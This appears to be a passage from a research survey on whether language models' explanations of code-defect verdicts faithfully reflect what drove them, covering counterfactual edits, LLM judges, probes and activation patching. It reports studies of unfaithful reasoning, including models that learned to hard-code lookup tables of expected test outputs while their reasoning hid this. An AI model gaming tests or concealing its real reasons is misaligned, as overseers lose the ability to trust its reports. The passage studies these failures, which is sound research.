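Testing all four versions is much better than testing one repair. A model that has only learned to flag `>` next to a length would answer "defective" for both versions in the left column and "correct" for both in the right. It would pass the original test but fail on the bottom row. A model that compares the two lines should get all four right and give a different reason for each defect.

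The method of Cito and colleagues could miss the second repair because it replaces tokens one for one and can't insert `- 1`. It does allow for predictions that depend on several places, but in their example both changes are needed, while here either is enough. An automatic search can therefore make the comparison look solely responsible just because it is easier to edit. It is safer to report that changing `>` to `>=` changes the verdict than to claim that `>` alone caused it.

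### Side effects and random variation

An edit to a program always affects several of its properties. *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024) requires counterfactual programs to be valid, to still solve their task and to differ only in the property under study, but it relaxes the last requirement for this reason and asks that as few properties as possible change. For example, changing `>` to `>=` alters the behaviour of `read_item`, but it also produces a more familiar comparison and may change how the tokenizer divides the line.

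A control edit in the same place can separate these effects. The condition `not index <= limit` means the same as `index > limit`, so the line looks different but the defect remains. If the verdict often changes to "correct" after this edit too, the model may be reacting to how the line looks. Lam and colleagues found a small loss for rewritten conditions, which suggests that such controls will usually leave a correct answer intact.

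Random variation is a problem because language models usually sample tokens, so the same program can get different explanations. Khatib et al. and Nguyen et al. set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. That makes runs easier to repeat, but it can exaggerate small effects. For example, an edit that lowers the probability of "defective" from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the verdict.

With access to the probabilities, an experimenter can report the size of the change. Otherwise, the experimenter can compare sampled explanations, as with deletion. If shares p₁ and p₂ of n explanations each make the claim, the standard error of the difference is

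SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

If 14 of 20 explanations make the claim before the edit and 10 of 20 make it afterwards, the difference is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.15, so chance could easily account for it. With 70 and 50 out of 100, the difference is the same but the standard error is 0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An automatic search may try hundreds of edits, some of which will seem to work by luck, so any edit it selects should have to change the output again in fresh samples.

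### Deciding whether the claim is the same

Counting explanations that make the same claim requires a rule for deciding when two claims are the same. Shared wording is an unreliable test. "An index equal to the length raises an error" shares few words with the original explanation of `read_item` but makes nearly the same claim, while "When index equals limit the final line does not read past the end of items" repeats most of its words but contradicts it. Khatib and colleagues rejected BLEU for this reason and had people compare the summaries. Two of the researchers judged 324 pairs by asking whether they could identify the edit from the difference between the summaries. They agreed on 96.6%, with a kappa of 0.928. They probably knew what edit to look for, which makes this question easier than deciding whether two explanations are equivalent.

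The right rule also depends on the link. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for code review agents, uses a language model to decide whether a comment has found a known bug. Its criteria include naming the same defect, edge case, incorrect behaviour or logical flaw. An explanation that blames `limit = len(items)` and one that blames `>` identify the same edge case, so they would probably both count. That is reasonable for scoring reviewers, but the score would not show that the explanations link to different parts of the program. To test links, the judge should separately record the condition (index equals limit), the code at fault (the comparison) and the consequence (reading past the end). If the experimenter has renamed a variable, the judge should treat the old and new names as equivalent.

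Language models could do this at scale, but their judgements need checking against people's. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 37% of the cases in which a judge wrongly accepted code to overlooked wrong behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that the outdated comment in their use-after-free example misled both the judge and the model that wrote the explanation. A judge that only compares two explanations doesn't need to see the code, and hiding the code prevents the edited names and comments from influencing the judge directly.

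## Whether the code an explanation cites determined the verdict

The operator in `read_item` can influence the words "using >" and still have nothing to do with the verdict. In the following version, a developer's comment gives the model a second reason to answer "defective":

```python
def read_item(items, index):
    limit = len(items)
    if index > limit:  # known off-by-one
        return None
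    return items[index]
```

Suppose the model answers "defective" entirely because of the comment. It then justifies that answer by citing the comparison, which is the obvious candidate, so its explanation is the same as before, and the operator influences the words "using >". But changing `>` to `>=` wouldn't change the verdict as long as the comment stays, whereas deleting the comment would.

The explanation is true and refers to the right code, but it gives the wrong reason for the verdict. Someone who believed it would expect the model to find the same error in code without comments.

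### Explaining before or after the verdict

An explanation written after the verdict can't have caused it, but it can still be an accurate report of what did. This is possible because the model can draw on the code and, through attention, on the internal values it computed while reaching the verdict. But the model's context also contains the verdict, and models can defend verdicts they didn't reach, as GPT-4o did when it explained false alarms in Johnson and colleagues' editor plugin.

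An explanation written before the verdict can influence it but doesn't have to. Hu and colleagues point out that a model could identify a vulnerability step by step in its reasoning and then give the verdict "Safe". Many current models reason at length, give a verdict and then write a short explanation for the user. The reasoning may have helped cause the verdict, but the explanation the user reads could not have, because it was written afterward.

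Experiments on when a model settles on its answer have produced conflicting results. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to predict the decision. In some cases the probe predicted it correctly before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the internal values towards the opposite decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often rationalised the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for final answers. When the experimenters pushed a model towards a wrong answer, its reasoning sometimes started from false premises, sometimes reached a conclusion that didn't follow, and often did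 both.

*Why2Speak* (2026) found no such early decision with its probes. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, they predicted the model's decision with scores of 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the text did about as well, at 0.631. The probe score rose to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, but the paper warns that a probe at this point may just pick up what the model has just written. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on school maths problems by stopping them after each step and asking for the answer. The answer wasn't available early on and emerged gradually.

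Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. A model can often guess from a request whether it will need a tool, but a maths problem requires intermediate results. Judging whether code is defective could resemble either task, since a model might guess from the comment in `read_item` or work out in several steps that index 3 gets past the check. An auditor can test this by asking for the verdict after zero, one, two or more sentences of reasoning. If the model answers "defective" in 95 of 100 runs without any reasoning, it hardly needed the reasoning to reach that verdict, although the reasoning may still describe the code that determined it.

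According to *The Last Word Often Wins*, a model that receives a finished chain of reasoning mostly relies on the answer stated in it and doesn't retrace the steps. So an experimenter who corrupts one step to test whether the model uses its reasoning should also remove any closing sentence that states the verdict, such as "so the function is defective". Otherwise the verdict may stay the same only because the model copied it from that sentence.

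### Two paths from the code to the verdict

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two paths. Information can travel from the prompt P through the written reasoning C to the answer A, or it can go straight from P to A. In the commented `read_item`, the reasoning might discuss only the comparison while the comment influences the verdict directly. Jia and colleagues require three properties of faithful reasoning:

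- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning by itself determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- *Completeness*: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity*: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Uncertainty here means entropy. Suppose a second model reads only the sentence "The check should use >=" and gives "defective" a probability of 0.95, for an entropy of 0.29 bits. If it read only the vaguer "I looked at how the function handles its bounds", the probability might be 0.5 and the entropy 1 bit. Reasoning can be sufficient but unnecessary if the first model would have given the same verdict without it. It can also be necessary but incomplete, as when the verdict depends on both the reasoning and an unmentioned comment.

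Several of the measures use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Others use gradients, which measure sensitivity to tiny changes.

| Property | Measure based on probabilities | Measure based on gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Entropy of the answer for a second model that has the reasoning | – |
| Completeness | KL divergence after blocking attention from the answer to the prompt (should be low) | Prompt's share of the total gradient (should be low) |
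| Necessity | KL divergence after blocking attention from the answer to the reasoning (should be high) | Reasoning's share of the total gradient (should be high) |

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B difficult science questions with a hint, and kept only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. According to four language models used as judges, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the KL measure of necessity ranked DeepSeek higher. In a later experiment, the KL measure of completeness depended heavily on the model's confidence in its answer. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients.

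This is a weak validation, because a meaningless measure would still rank two models correctly half the time. The gradient shares also add up values over all tokens, so long reasoning may seem more necessary just because it is long. Blocking attention stops the answer from drawing on the prompt directly, but the internal values at the reasoning's positions already contain information from the prompt, including some that does not appear in the reasoning's text.

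One of their experiments is closer to what a link between an explanation and code needs. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. They then changed the guessed number either only in the prompt or only in the reasoning, and compared how far each change moved the answer:

routing = (KL from changing the reasoning − KL from changing the prompt) / (sum of the two)

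The routing score lies between −1, when only the prompt matters, and 1, when only the reasoning matters. With standard reinforcement learning, it became increasingly negative during training. The model followed the guess more often but seldom mentioned it. An experimenter could test the comment in `read_item` the same way, replacing "known off-by-one" with "bounds checked" first in the code and then in reasoning that quotes it. If the divergences were 0.1 for the code and 0.3 for the reasoning, the score would be 0.5, so the comment would influence the verdict mostly through the reasoning.

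Jia and colleagues also ran an experiment on code, in which models produced repairs rather than verdicts. Models from Google's Gemma 3 family received faulty programs along with some tests, and training rewarded them for passing those tests. They learned to return lookup tables of the expected outputs. The pass rate approached 100% on the visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden tests. After standard training, the reasoning almost never mentioned the lookup tables. Such reasoning can analyse a faulty line in detail even though the answer depends on the tests. In the most stable alternative to standard training, only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to the training update. Models trained this way mentioned the lookup tables much more often but kept using them.

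### Comparing what matters with what explanations cite

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method that needs only a model's text output. They begin with a question about which of two candidates is better qualified as a nurse. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. After they swapped the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman, now the other candidate, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender. The method looks for such gaps systematically:

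1. A second language model lists the *concepts* in a question, such as the candidates' ages, with other plausible values for each.
2. It edits the question by replacing or removing one concept and leaving everything else unchanged.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. The *causal effect* of a concept is the KL divergence between the answers to the edited and the original question, averaged over the edits.
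5. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations, for the original and edited questions, that present the concept as an influence. The second language model makes this judgement.
6. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between these two sets of effects.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so Matton and colleagues fit a statistical model to the whole dataset. They assume that concepts of the same kind, such as those describing a person's identity, have effects of similar size across questions. They fit a second model in the same way for the correlations, because most questions contain only a few concepts.

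The study tested three models on two datasets, neither of which concerns code. One has 30 questions that invite social stereotypes, and the other has 30 from medical licensing exams. The table shows the average faithfulness scores with 90% intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
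| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models is uncertain, and all three models are now old. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale, and the model has to choose which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. It almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model decline to answer when a question mentions social identity.

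In a medical case, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so even explanations written before the answer can omit influential information.

### The same method on `read_item`

For code, the concepts are program entities. Suppose that in the commented function, the operator `>` has a causal effect of 0.6 on the verdict, the comment 0.5, the variable name `limit` 0.1 and the function name 0.0. An edit that lowers the probability of "defective" from 0.90 to 0.46, for example, has an effect of 0.6.

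Compare two explanations. The first, "The check uses >, but the name limit suggests that index must stay below it", cites the operator and the variable name. The second, "The check uses >, and the comment confirms that this is an off-by-one error", cites the operator and the comment. For simplicity, suppose the model gives the same explanation every time, so each entity scores 1 if cited and 0 if not.

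| Program entity | Causal effect | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator `>` | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Variable name `limit` | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Function name | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Correlation with the causal effects* | | *0.20* | *0.98* |

The correlation comes from the usual formula,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

where x stands for the causal effects and y for the citations. The mean effect is 0.3, so the deviations are 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. For the first explanation, the deviations of the citations are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The numerator is 0.15 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.10 and the denominator is √0.26, or about 0.51, which gives 0.20. For the second explanation, all four products are positive and add up to 0.50, which gives 0.98.

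The score has three weaknesses for programs. It ignores the overall size of the effects, so it would still be 0.98 if every effect were ten times smaller and the verdict depended mostly on something else. It is undefined if an explanation cites all four entities, because a correlation can't be computed when the citations don't vary. It also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the program. Adding six entities that have no effect and that the first explanation doesn't cite, such as individual brackets, raises its score from 0.20 to 0.53, though the explanation is the same. Scores are therefore comparable only if the experimenter fixes the list of entities in advance.

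*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that checks only whether an explanation ranks the effects in the right order. If we apply it loosely to the example and ignore ties, the first explanation gets three out of four pairs right and the second gets all four. The first does quite well despite leaving out the comment, because it also gets credit for ranking the variable name above the function name, even though their effects differ by only 0.1.

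When Toker and colleagues change one concept, they also change every concept that depends on it, whereas Matton and colleagues keep everything else fixed. A developer who corrected the operator in `read_item` would probably delete the comment as well. Keeping the comment isolates the operator's effect but leaves a comment that contradicts the code. Making both changes shows the effect of a realistic repair, but it attributes some of the comment's influence to the operator. Either edit is reasonable as long as the experimenter reports which one produced the result.

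### Omitted influences and idle citations

The first explanation omits the comment, which influenced the verdict, and cites the variable name, which had little influence on it. A single correlation can't separate these two faults.

For an audit, the omission is usually worse. It hides the model's reliance on comments, so auditors would not know to test it on code with misleading comments or none. An idle citation makes the model's analysis look more thorough than it was. In the bake-sale question, GPT-4o's explanations did both, omitting wealth and citing the men's activities. Listing omitted influences and idle citations separately, with the size of each effect, is more useful than reporting only the correlation.

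An explanation of a bug normally names the fault, not every line the verdict depended on, so some omissions are harmless. The final line of `read_item` matters to the verdict because without it there would be no read past the end, but a short explanation could leave it out without misleading anyone. Matton and colleagues treat omitting a concept as implying that it had no influence, which seems too strict for code unless the prompt asked for a complete list.

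An entity that affects the verdict can also appear to have no effect when the experimenter changes one entity at a time, because redundant cues such as the operator and the comment can mask each other. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and they suggest changing several at once. For `read_item`, that means also testing the version with `>=` and no comment.

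### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Real patches provide ready-made edits. Lu and colleagues took 114 publicly reported vulnerabilities and gave ten models each function before and after the developers had fixed it. They scored the models on *detection*, which counts only the verdict, and on *reasoning*, which also requires the stated cause of a vulnerability to match the one experts had verified.

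The strongest models had detection F1 scores of about 60–65%, but their reasoning F1 scores ranged from about 29% to 50%. The gap was wider for Llama 3.1 8B. With a basic prompt, it flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but identified the right cause in fewer than 10%. Naming the type of weakness in the prompt reduced the share of correct verdicts with a wrong cause from 34.6% to 26.1%. GPT-5 judged whether the causes matched. In a sample that two people also labelled, it misjudged 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches.

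No model reasoned correctly about both versions in as many as 30% of the pairs, but this low rate could come mostly from failures on the vulnerable version. It therefore doesn't establish Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model that correctly identifies a vulnerability fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. For example, a model that reasons correctly about the vulnerable version in 40 of 100 pairs and about both versions in 28 fails on the patch in 12 of those 40 pairs, or 30%.

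Comparing an explanation with an expert's diagnosis tests whether the explanation is correct, but the same pairs of vulnerable and patched code could also test whether the cited code influenced the verdict. If a model's explanation cites a missing bounds check, and the model still labels the code "vulnerable" after the patch adds the check, the missing check probably didn't decide the verdict. As with other edits, the experimenter would have to see whether the new explanation cites a different flaw and whether the patch changed anything else.

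Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, give a reason to expect many such cases. They trained five language models to recognise vulnerable functions. Models trained to give only a verdict did well when the harmless functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, but raised many false alarms on patched versions of vulnerable functions. These models seem to have partly learned what kind of function tends to be vulnerable, which a patch barely changes. Training the models to write out their reasoning reduced the problem, but they then missed more vulnerabilities.

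### Why a correct explanation isn't enough

In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), 93.6% of human reviewers' ratings for Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations were the maximum for both correctness and comprehensiveness. The paper suggests that models explain a vulnerability better when they have a coherent internal representation of it. This may be right, but the ratings can't show it because the reviewers were rating the text.

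The audit in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* shows that an explanation can be correct without explaining how the verdict was reached. Two reviewers found nearly all of GPT-5.4's explanations correct. But the explanations could not be faithful to a verdict by GPT-5.4, because the prompt forbade it to give one. A separately trained detector decided whether each function was vulnerable.

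In a separate test, GPT-5.4 also gave verdicts, of which 68.3% were correct when it saw only the code and 65.4% when it also received its own explanations. Accurate descriptions therefore didn't help it judge the code. In one explanation, GPT-5.4 correctly noted that no visible check kept an array index within bounds, yet it called the same function non-vulnerable when it saw only the code. A model can thus describe the decisive fact when asked about memory access and still not use it when asked for a verdict.

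The separate detector did use the explanations, with an F1 score of 77.2%, compared with 69.9% for a detector trained on code alone. But the accuracy of the explanations made little difference. The reviewers rated only 58% and 66% of a weaker model's explanations as fully correct, and a detector trained on them reached 76.4%. The paper suggests that the detector may learn to ignore unsupported details.

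Conversely, an explanation can be wrong but faithful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly blamed `sprintf` in the C function with the faulty `strncpy` call. If replacing `sprintf` with a bounded version changed the verdict, the explanation would be faithful even though the diagnosis was wrong. A correct verdict doesn't show that the cited code determined it either, since the model can reach it by detecting the fault, relying on a comment or guessing.

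A developer can confirm the error in `read_item` by calling it with a three-item list and index 3, whatever made the model flag it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strong for a single bug report like this one. Faithfulness matters more when people use explanations to decide whether to trust the model on code they won't check.

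### When the model's answers vary

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to the tests themselves. Comparing a model's answers before and after an edit assumes that the answer would have stayed the same without the edit. Because answers vary between runs, a single pair of runs is weak evidence of the edit's effect.

This objection is strong against tests that run each program once, but weaker against the method of Matton and colleagues, which defines an effect as a change in the distribution of answers and so allows for variation between runs. Repeated sampling can estimate that change, but detecting a small effect takes many runs. If renaming `limit` lowers the probability of "defective" from 0.90 to 0.85, 50 runs of each version would be too few to distinguish the effect from random variation, but 1,000 would show it clearly. Setting the temperature to zero avoids the need for repeated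 runs but hides how often the model would give a different answer in normal use.

Running the same prompt more times doesn't help with the other problems that Herrewijnen and colleagues raise. A missing comma or a different capital letter can change a model's output, so measuring the effect of wording requires several versions of the prompt. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so every run should include that request, even if the experimenter only wants the verdict.

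They also note that models may ignore the input and answer from prior knowledge, which they consider a reason to distrust tests that remove or change parts of the input. But they concede that ignoring the input can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, and this seems the better reading. If an explanation cites the operator as the fault and the verdict stays the same after every correction of that fault, the explanation is wrong about what the verdict depended on.

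Repeated sampling also can't show what determined the verdict in a single run. One model might rely on the operator in half of its runs and on the comment in the other half, and always cite the one it used. Another might weigh both in every run but cite one of them at random. Both models could give the same proportions of verdicts and citations before and after every edit, although only the first explains its verdict faithfully every time. Telling them apart would require examining the computation within a run, for instance by activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another.

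## Testing links by changing activations inside the model

Activation patching copies a model's internal values, called activations, which include the vector that each layer passes on at each position. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compare patching to debugging. A programmer pauses a program at the same breakpoint on two inputs, copies a variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the first run now produces the second run's output, that variable controls the output.

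### Copying a value from one run into another

Suppose an experimenter asks a model what this program prints:

```python
a = 3
b = a
print(b)
```

A second program is identical except that its first line is `a = 7`. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on the first program. It answers 3.
2. Run it on the second program, where it answers 7, and save the vectors at every position and layer.
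3. Run it on the first program again, but replace the vector at one position and layer with the saved one. The later layers continue from there.

The experimenter repeats the third step for other positions and layers. If the model passes the value along from line to line, the answers might look like this (the results are invented):

| Position of the copied vector | Before the first layer | In a middle layer | After the last layer |
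|---|---|---|---|
| The number on line 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| The `a` on line 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| The last token of the prompt | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Two of the three 7s are predictable. Before the first layer, a vector contains only its own token, so copying it is the same as editing the source. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the vector at the last token, so copying that vector always copies the answer. The middle 7 is the informative one because it shows that by the middle layers the value had moved to the `a` on line 2 and the model used it from there. Editing the source can show only that the answer depends on the number in line 1.

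Both programs must have the same number of tokens, or the positions won't match. Copying vectors from positions before the changed number has no effect, because the two runs are identical there.

A patch can also move the answer part of the way. *Test, then Route* (2026) measures this with

R = (D_patched − D_first) / (D_second − D_first)

where D is the model's raw score for one answer minus its score for the other. If D for "7" against "3" is −4 in the first run, 6 in the second and 1 in the patched run, then R = 5/10 = 0.5. Some patches simply break the model, so the paper counts a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together keep a probability of at least 0.30. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) adds a control that copies vectors at tokens that are the same in both prompts. If this changes the answer too, the original effect may have little to do with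 the token that differs.

To test influence on the verdict in `read_item`, the second program could use `>=`, and D would compare "defective" with "correct". To test influence on the wording, renaming `limit` to `bound` throughout the program is more suitable because the verdict should stay the same. Patching can then show where the second "limit" in the explanation came from. If copying the vectors at the first mention in the explanation changes the second to "bound", the name came from that first mention. If only vectors from the code have this effect, the name came directly from the code.

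### Following a variable through a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used patching on programs that consist only of assignments. Each program has 16 of them, followed by a line that asks for the value of one variable. Shortened to the lines that matter, one program reads:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8. A chain can have one to four assignments, and the other lines contain distracting chains, some of which branch off from the right one. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters from scratch on 450,000 such programs. It has 12 layers with 8 heads each and answered over 99.9% of the test programs correctly.

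For every program, Wu and colleagues made a second version with a different number at the start of the chain. Patching showed the number moving along the right-hand sides of the assignments, from the `8` to the `b` in `q = b` and the `q` in `z = q`, and then to the query. They also patched the outputs of single heads to find out which ones move it. Head 5 in layer 6 and, to a lesser extent, head 7 in layer 7 carry out the first step along the chain. Heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 carry out the next two, and three heads in layer 11 move the number to the position where the model answers. One head in layer 8 takes part in two different steps, which suggests that the model reuses the same mechanism.

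The model handles some programs differently. If the number is on line 1 and the chain has at least two assignments, the number goes straight to the final colon in layer 1. This shortcut is a remnant of early training, when the model often guessed the number on line 1 because long chains tend to start there. It is sensitive to program length, and accuracy on programs with the answer on line 1 dropped sharply when they had fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. When the answer was further down, the model could follow chains of up to 13 assignments, far longer than any in its training data.

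The pattern also fails for chains of four assignments, where the signal disappears after the second assignment even though the model still answers correctly. The number may be spread over several positions, so no single patch can transfer it, but the study doesn't establish this.

Because of the shortcut, an explanation can be true of the program without describing what the model did. Suppose a model explained its answer with "z is q, q is b, and b is 8". This would be true of the program whether the model had followed the chain or taken the number from line 1. Changing the 8 to a 5 would change the answer in both cases, so only patching shows which one happened.

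### From toy programs to real code and prose

This setup is very different from prose explanations of real code. The model had never processed natural language, its answers were single digits, and its programs had no functions, comparisons or comments.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, come closer. They wrote 45 short Python functions and two variants of each, one with a name or comment changed to contradict the code and one with the code changed to contradict the name or comment. All variants have matching tokens. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted the functions' outputs and wrote unit tests, and they often followed the misleading names and comments. When the models predicted outputs, early layers were sensitive to patches at the changed words or code, middle layers to patches at a few tokens in between, and late layers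 to patches near the end of the prompt. The predicted outputs are still short values, which are much easier to compare than sentences.

Campos and colleagues ask Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether programs are correct. They copy part of the vector at the last token before the answer from one program's run into another's. They use training to choose the part, so that the model gives the second program the first program's verdict. This can locate the verdict in the activations just before the model gives it, but it can't show which variable or statement led to the verdict, because the two programs usually solve different problems.

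Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, applied patching to prose explanations, though not of code. They measured how patching each position and layer affected a model's answer and its explanation, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets of effects. On commonsense questions, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 scored 18 out of 100 on this measure before instruction training and 39 after.

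This score compares influence on the verdict with influence on the explanation's wording, but doesn't check what the explanation refers to. In the version of `read_item` with the comment "known off-by-one", the comment might influence both the verdict and an explanation that mentions only the operator. The score would then be high because the two sets of effects are similar, even though the explanation omits the comment's role. The correlation test by Matton and colleagues would detect the omission because it checks what the explanation cites.

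### What an explanation's activations contain and its words omit

Perhaps an explanation would be more trustworthy if the model's activations contained the correct answer while it wrote the explanation. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tested this idea. Their models receive an input and an explanation, followed by a claim that a program can check, such as a function's time complexity. During training, a simple classifier averages the vectors at the explanation's positions and tries to predict the checker's label. The total training loss is

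L = L_text + λ₁ · L_claim + λ₂ · L_label

where L_text measures errors in predicting the text, L_claim errors in the claim and L_label the classifier's errors. The last term changes the model as well as the classifier, so training pushes the label into the explanation's activations.

The 12 labels for code included the type of algorithm and whether the function modifies its input. The classifier predicted them with an average accuracy of 98.6%, compared with 28.6% when the model had trained without the last term. The model's own explanations were garbled because of a fault in the tokenizer, so Ananthula and Kumarappan repeated the experiment using GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and its standard tokenizer. The classifier then got every label right, and the explanations were fluent but wrong. For a selection sort, the model correctly gave the time complexity as O(n²), but its explanation was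 "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". The explanations gave the right time complexity in about 18% of cases, less than the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

This result is less surprising given that Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code. They acknowledge this, but argue that the gap is structural because the extra term rewards the right activations and not the right words. Increasing the term's weight 10,000-fold didn't improve the prose, and a GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text did no better than one trained from scratch. But all these models learned from mismatched explanations, so the comparisons can't show how large the gap would be with matching ones.

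The experiment does show that a classifier can read the correct algorithm from an explanation's activations while the explanation describes a different one. This is possible because attention lets the activations at the explanation's positions carry information from the code, whatever words the model writes there. An auditor therefore can't infer from an accurate classifier that the explanation is true, or that it reports what determined the verdict.

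The paper's main patching result comes from a model with only two layers, tested on an artificial task with eight possible states. Ananthula and Kumarappan copied the vectors at the explanation's positions between 64 pairs of examples. When they copied the vectors after the first layer, the claim followed them in 73–89% of cases for models trained with the label term, and in 31% for a model trained without it. Copying after the second layer gave a rate of 0% for every model, because no layer remained to carry information from the explanation to the claim. So the explanation's activations influenced the claim in this task, but the paper reports no such test for code.

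Patching gave a less clear result for mathematical proofs checked by the program Lean. It strongly affected the classifier, but its effect on the model's own claim was no larger in a model trained with the label term (5.3) than in one trained only to predict text (6.1).

Two other settings used Go positions and factual claims. For Go, the classifier predicted which of ten ranges the winning chances fell into with 81% accuracy, compared with 25% without the label term. For factual claims, its accuracy was only 44% when given the evidence alone, but up to 99% when also given the claim, whose wording revealed much of the answer. High accuracy can therefore come from a part of the text other than the one under study.

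### What a vulnerability detector responds to

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) examined how Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, judges whether C and C++ functions are vulnerable. They used 472 functions, half of them vulnerable. They concluded that the model relies on "safety detectors", attention heads that detect safe patterns such as bounds checks, and answers "vulnerable" when these heads detect none.

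The evidence for safety detectors is a score for each head:

I = (m_vulnerable − m_safe) + 0.5 · (H_safe − H_vulnerable)

Here m is the head's average maximum attention weight and H is the entropy of its attention, which is high when the head spreads its attention widely. The five top-ranked heads all have negative scores, between −0.41 and −0.49, so their attention is more concentrated in safe code. This doesn't show that they recognise safety, because the vulnerable functions may have been longer, which would give a head more tokens to spread its attention over. The study's counts of active units are consistent with a difference in length. Some counts for a single layer reach about 220,000, so they seem to be totals over all tokens, and they were much higher for vulnerable functions.

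The ablation results fit the theory poorly. Switching off a safety detector should make safe code look vulnerable, but the model mostly answered "safe" in two tests by Al Atiiq and colleagues. When they switched off one of the five heads, accuracy fell from 100% to 95.1% on safe functions and to 61.5% on vulnerable ones. (Both start at 100% because the test used only functions the model had classified correctly.) When they replaced layer 11's activations with their averages, accuracy fell further, to 64.9% on safe functions and 6.0% on vulnerable ones.

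The paper says that the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it finds no safe pattern, but later says that its default is neutral or safe. The percentages suggest the second. They fit a test set of about 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the functions the model classified correctly, it recognised only about a third of the 236 vulnerable ones and labelled most code safe.

Al Atiiq and colleagues also inserted the average activations of safe functions into the model's runs on vulnerable ones. This changed over 45% of the verdicts at layer 14 and fewer than 20% in the first ten layers. The middle layers therefore seem important for the verdict, but an average over many functions can't link a verdict to a specific line of code.

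Still, a model *could* work by looking for safe patterns, and this would affect what its explanations mean. Suppose a model answers "defective" for `read_item` because it finds no familiar, correct bounds check, and then explains that "the final line reads past the end of items". The explanation is true and refers to the final line, but that line may have played no part in the verdict, which depended on the missing check. A link for influence would have to point to the guard and record what the model failed to find there.

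Changing `>` to `>=` doesn't distinguish this model from one that detects the fault, because the edit both removes a fault and adds a safe pattern. Adding a useless check such as `if limit < 0: return None` would be more informative. The length of a list is never negative, so the function would still be defective. If the verdict changes to "correct", the model is probably responding to the presence of checks rather than to what they do. Al Atiiq and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this weakness, but they didn't test it.

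### Why patching can mislead

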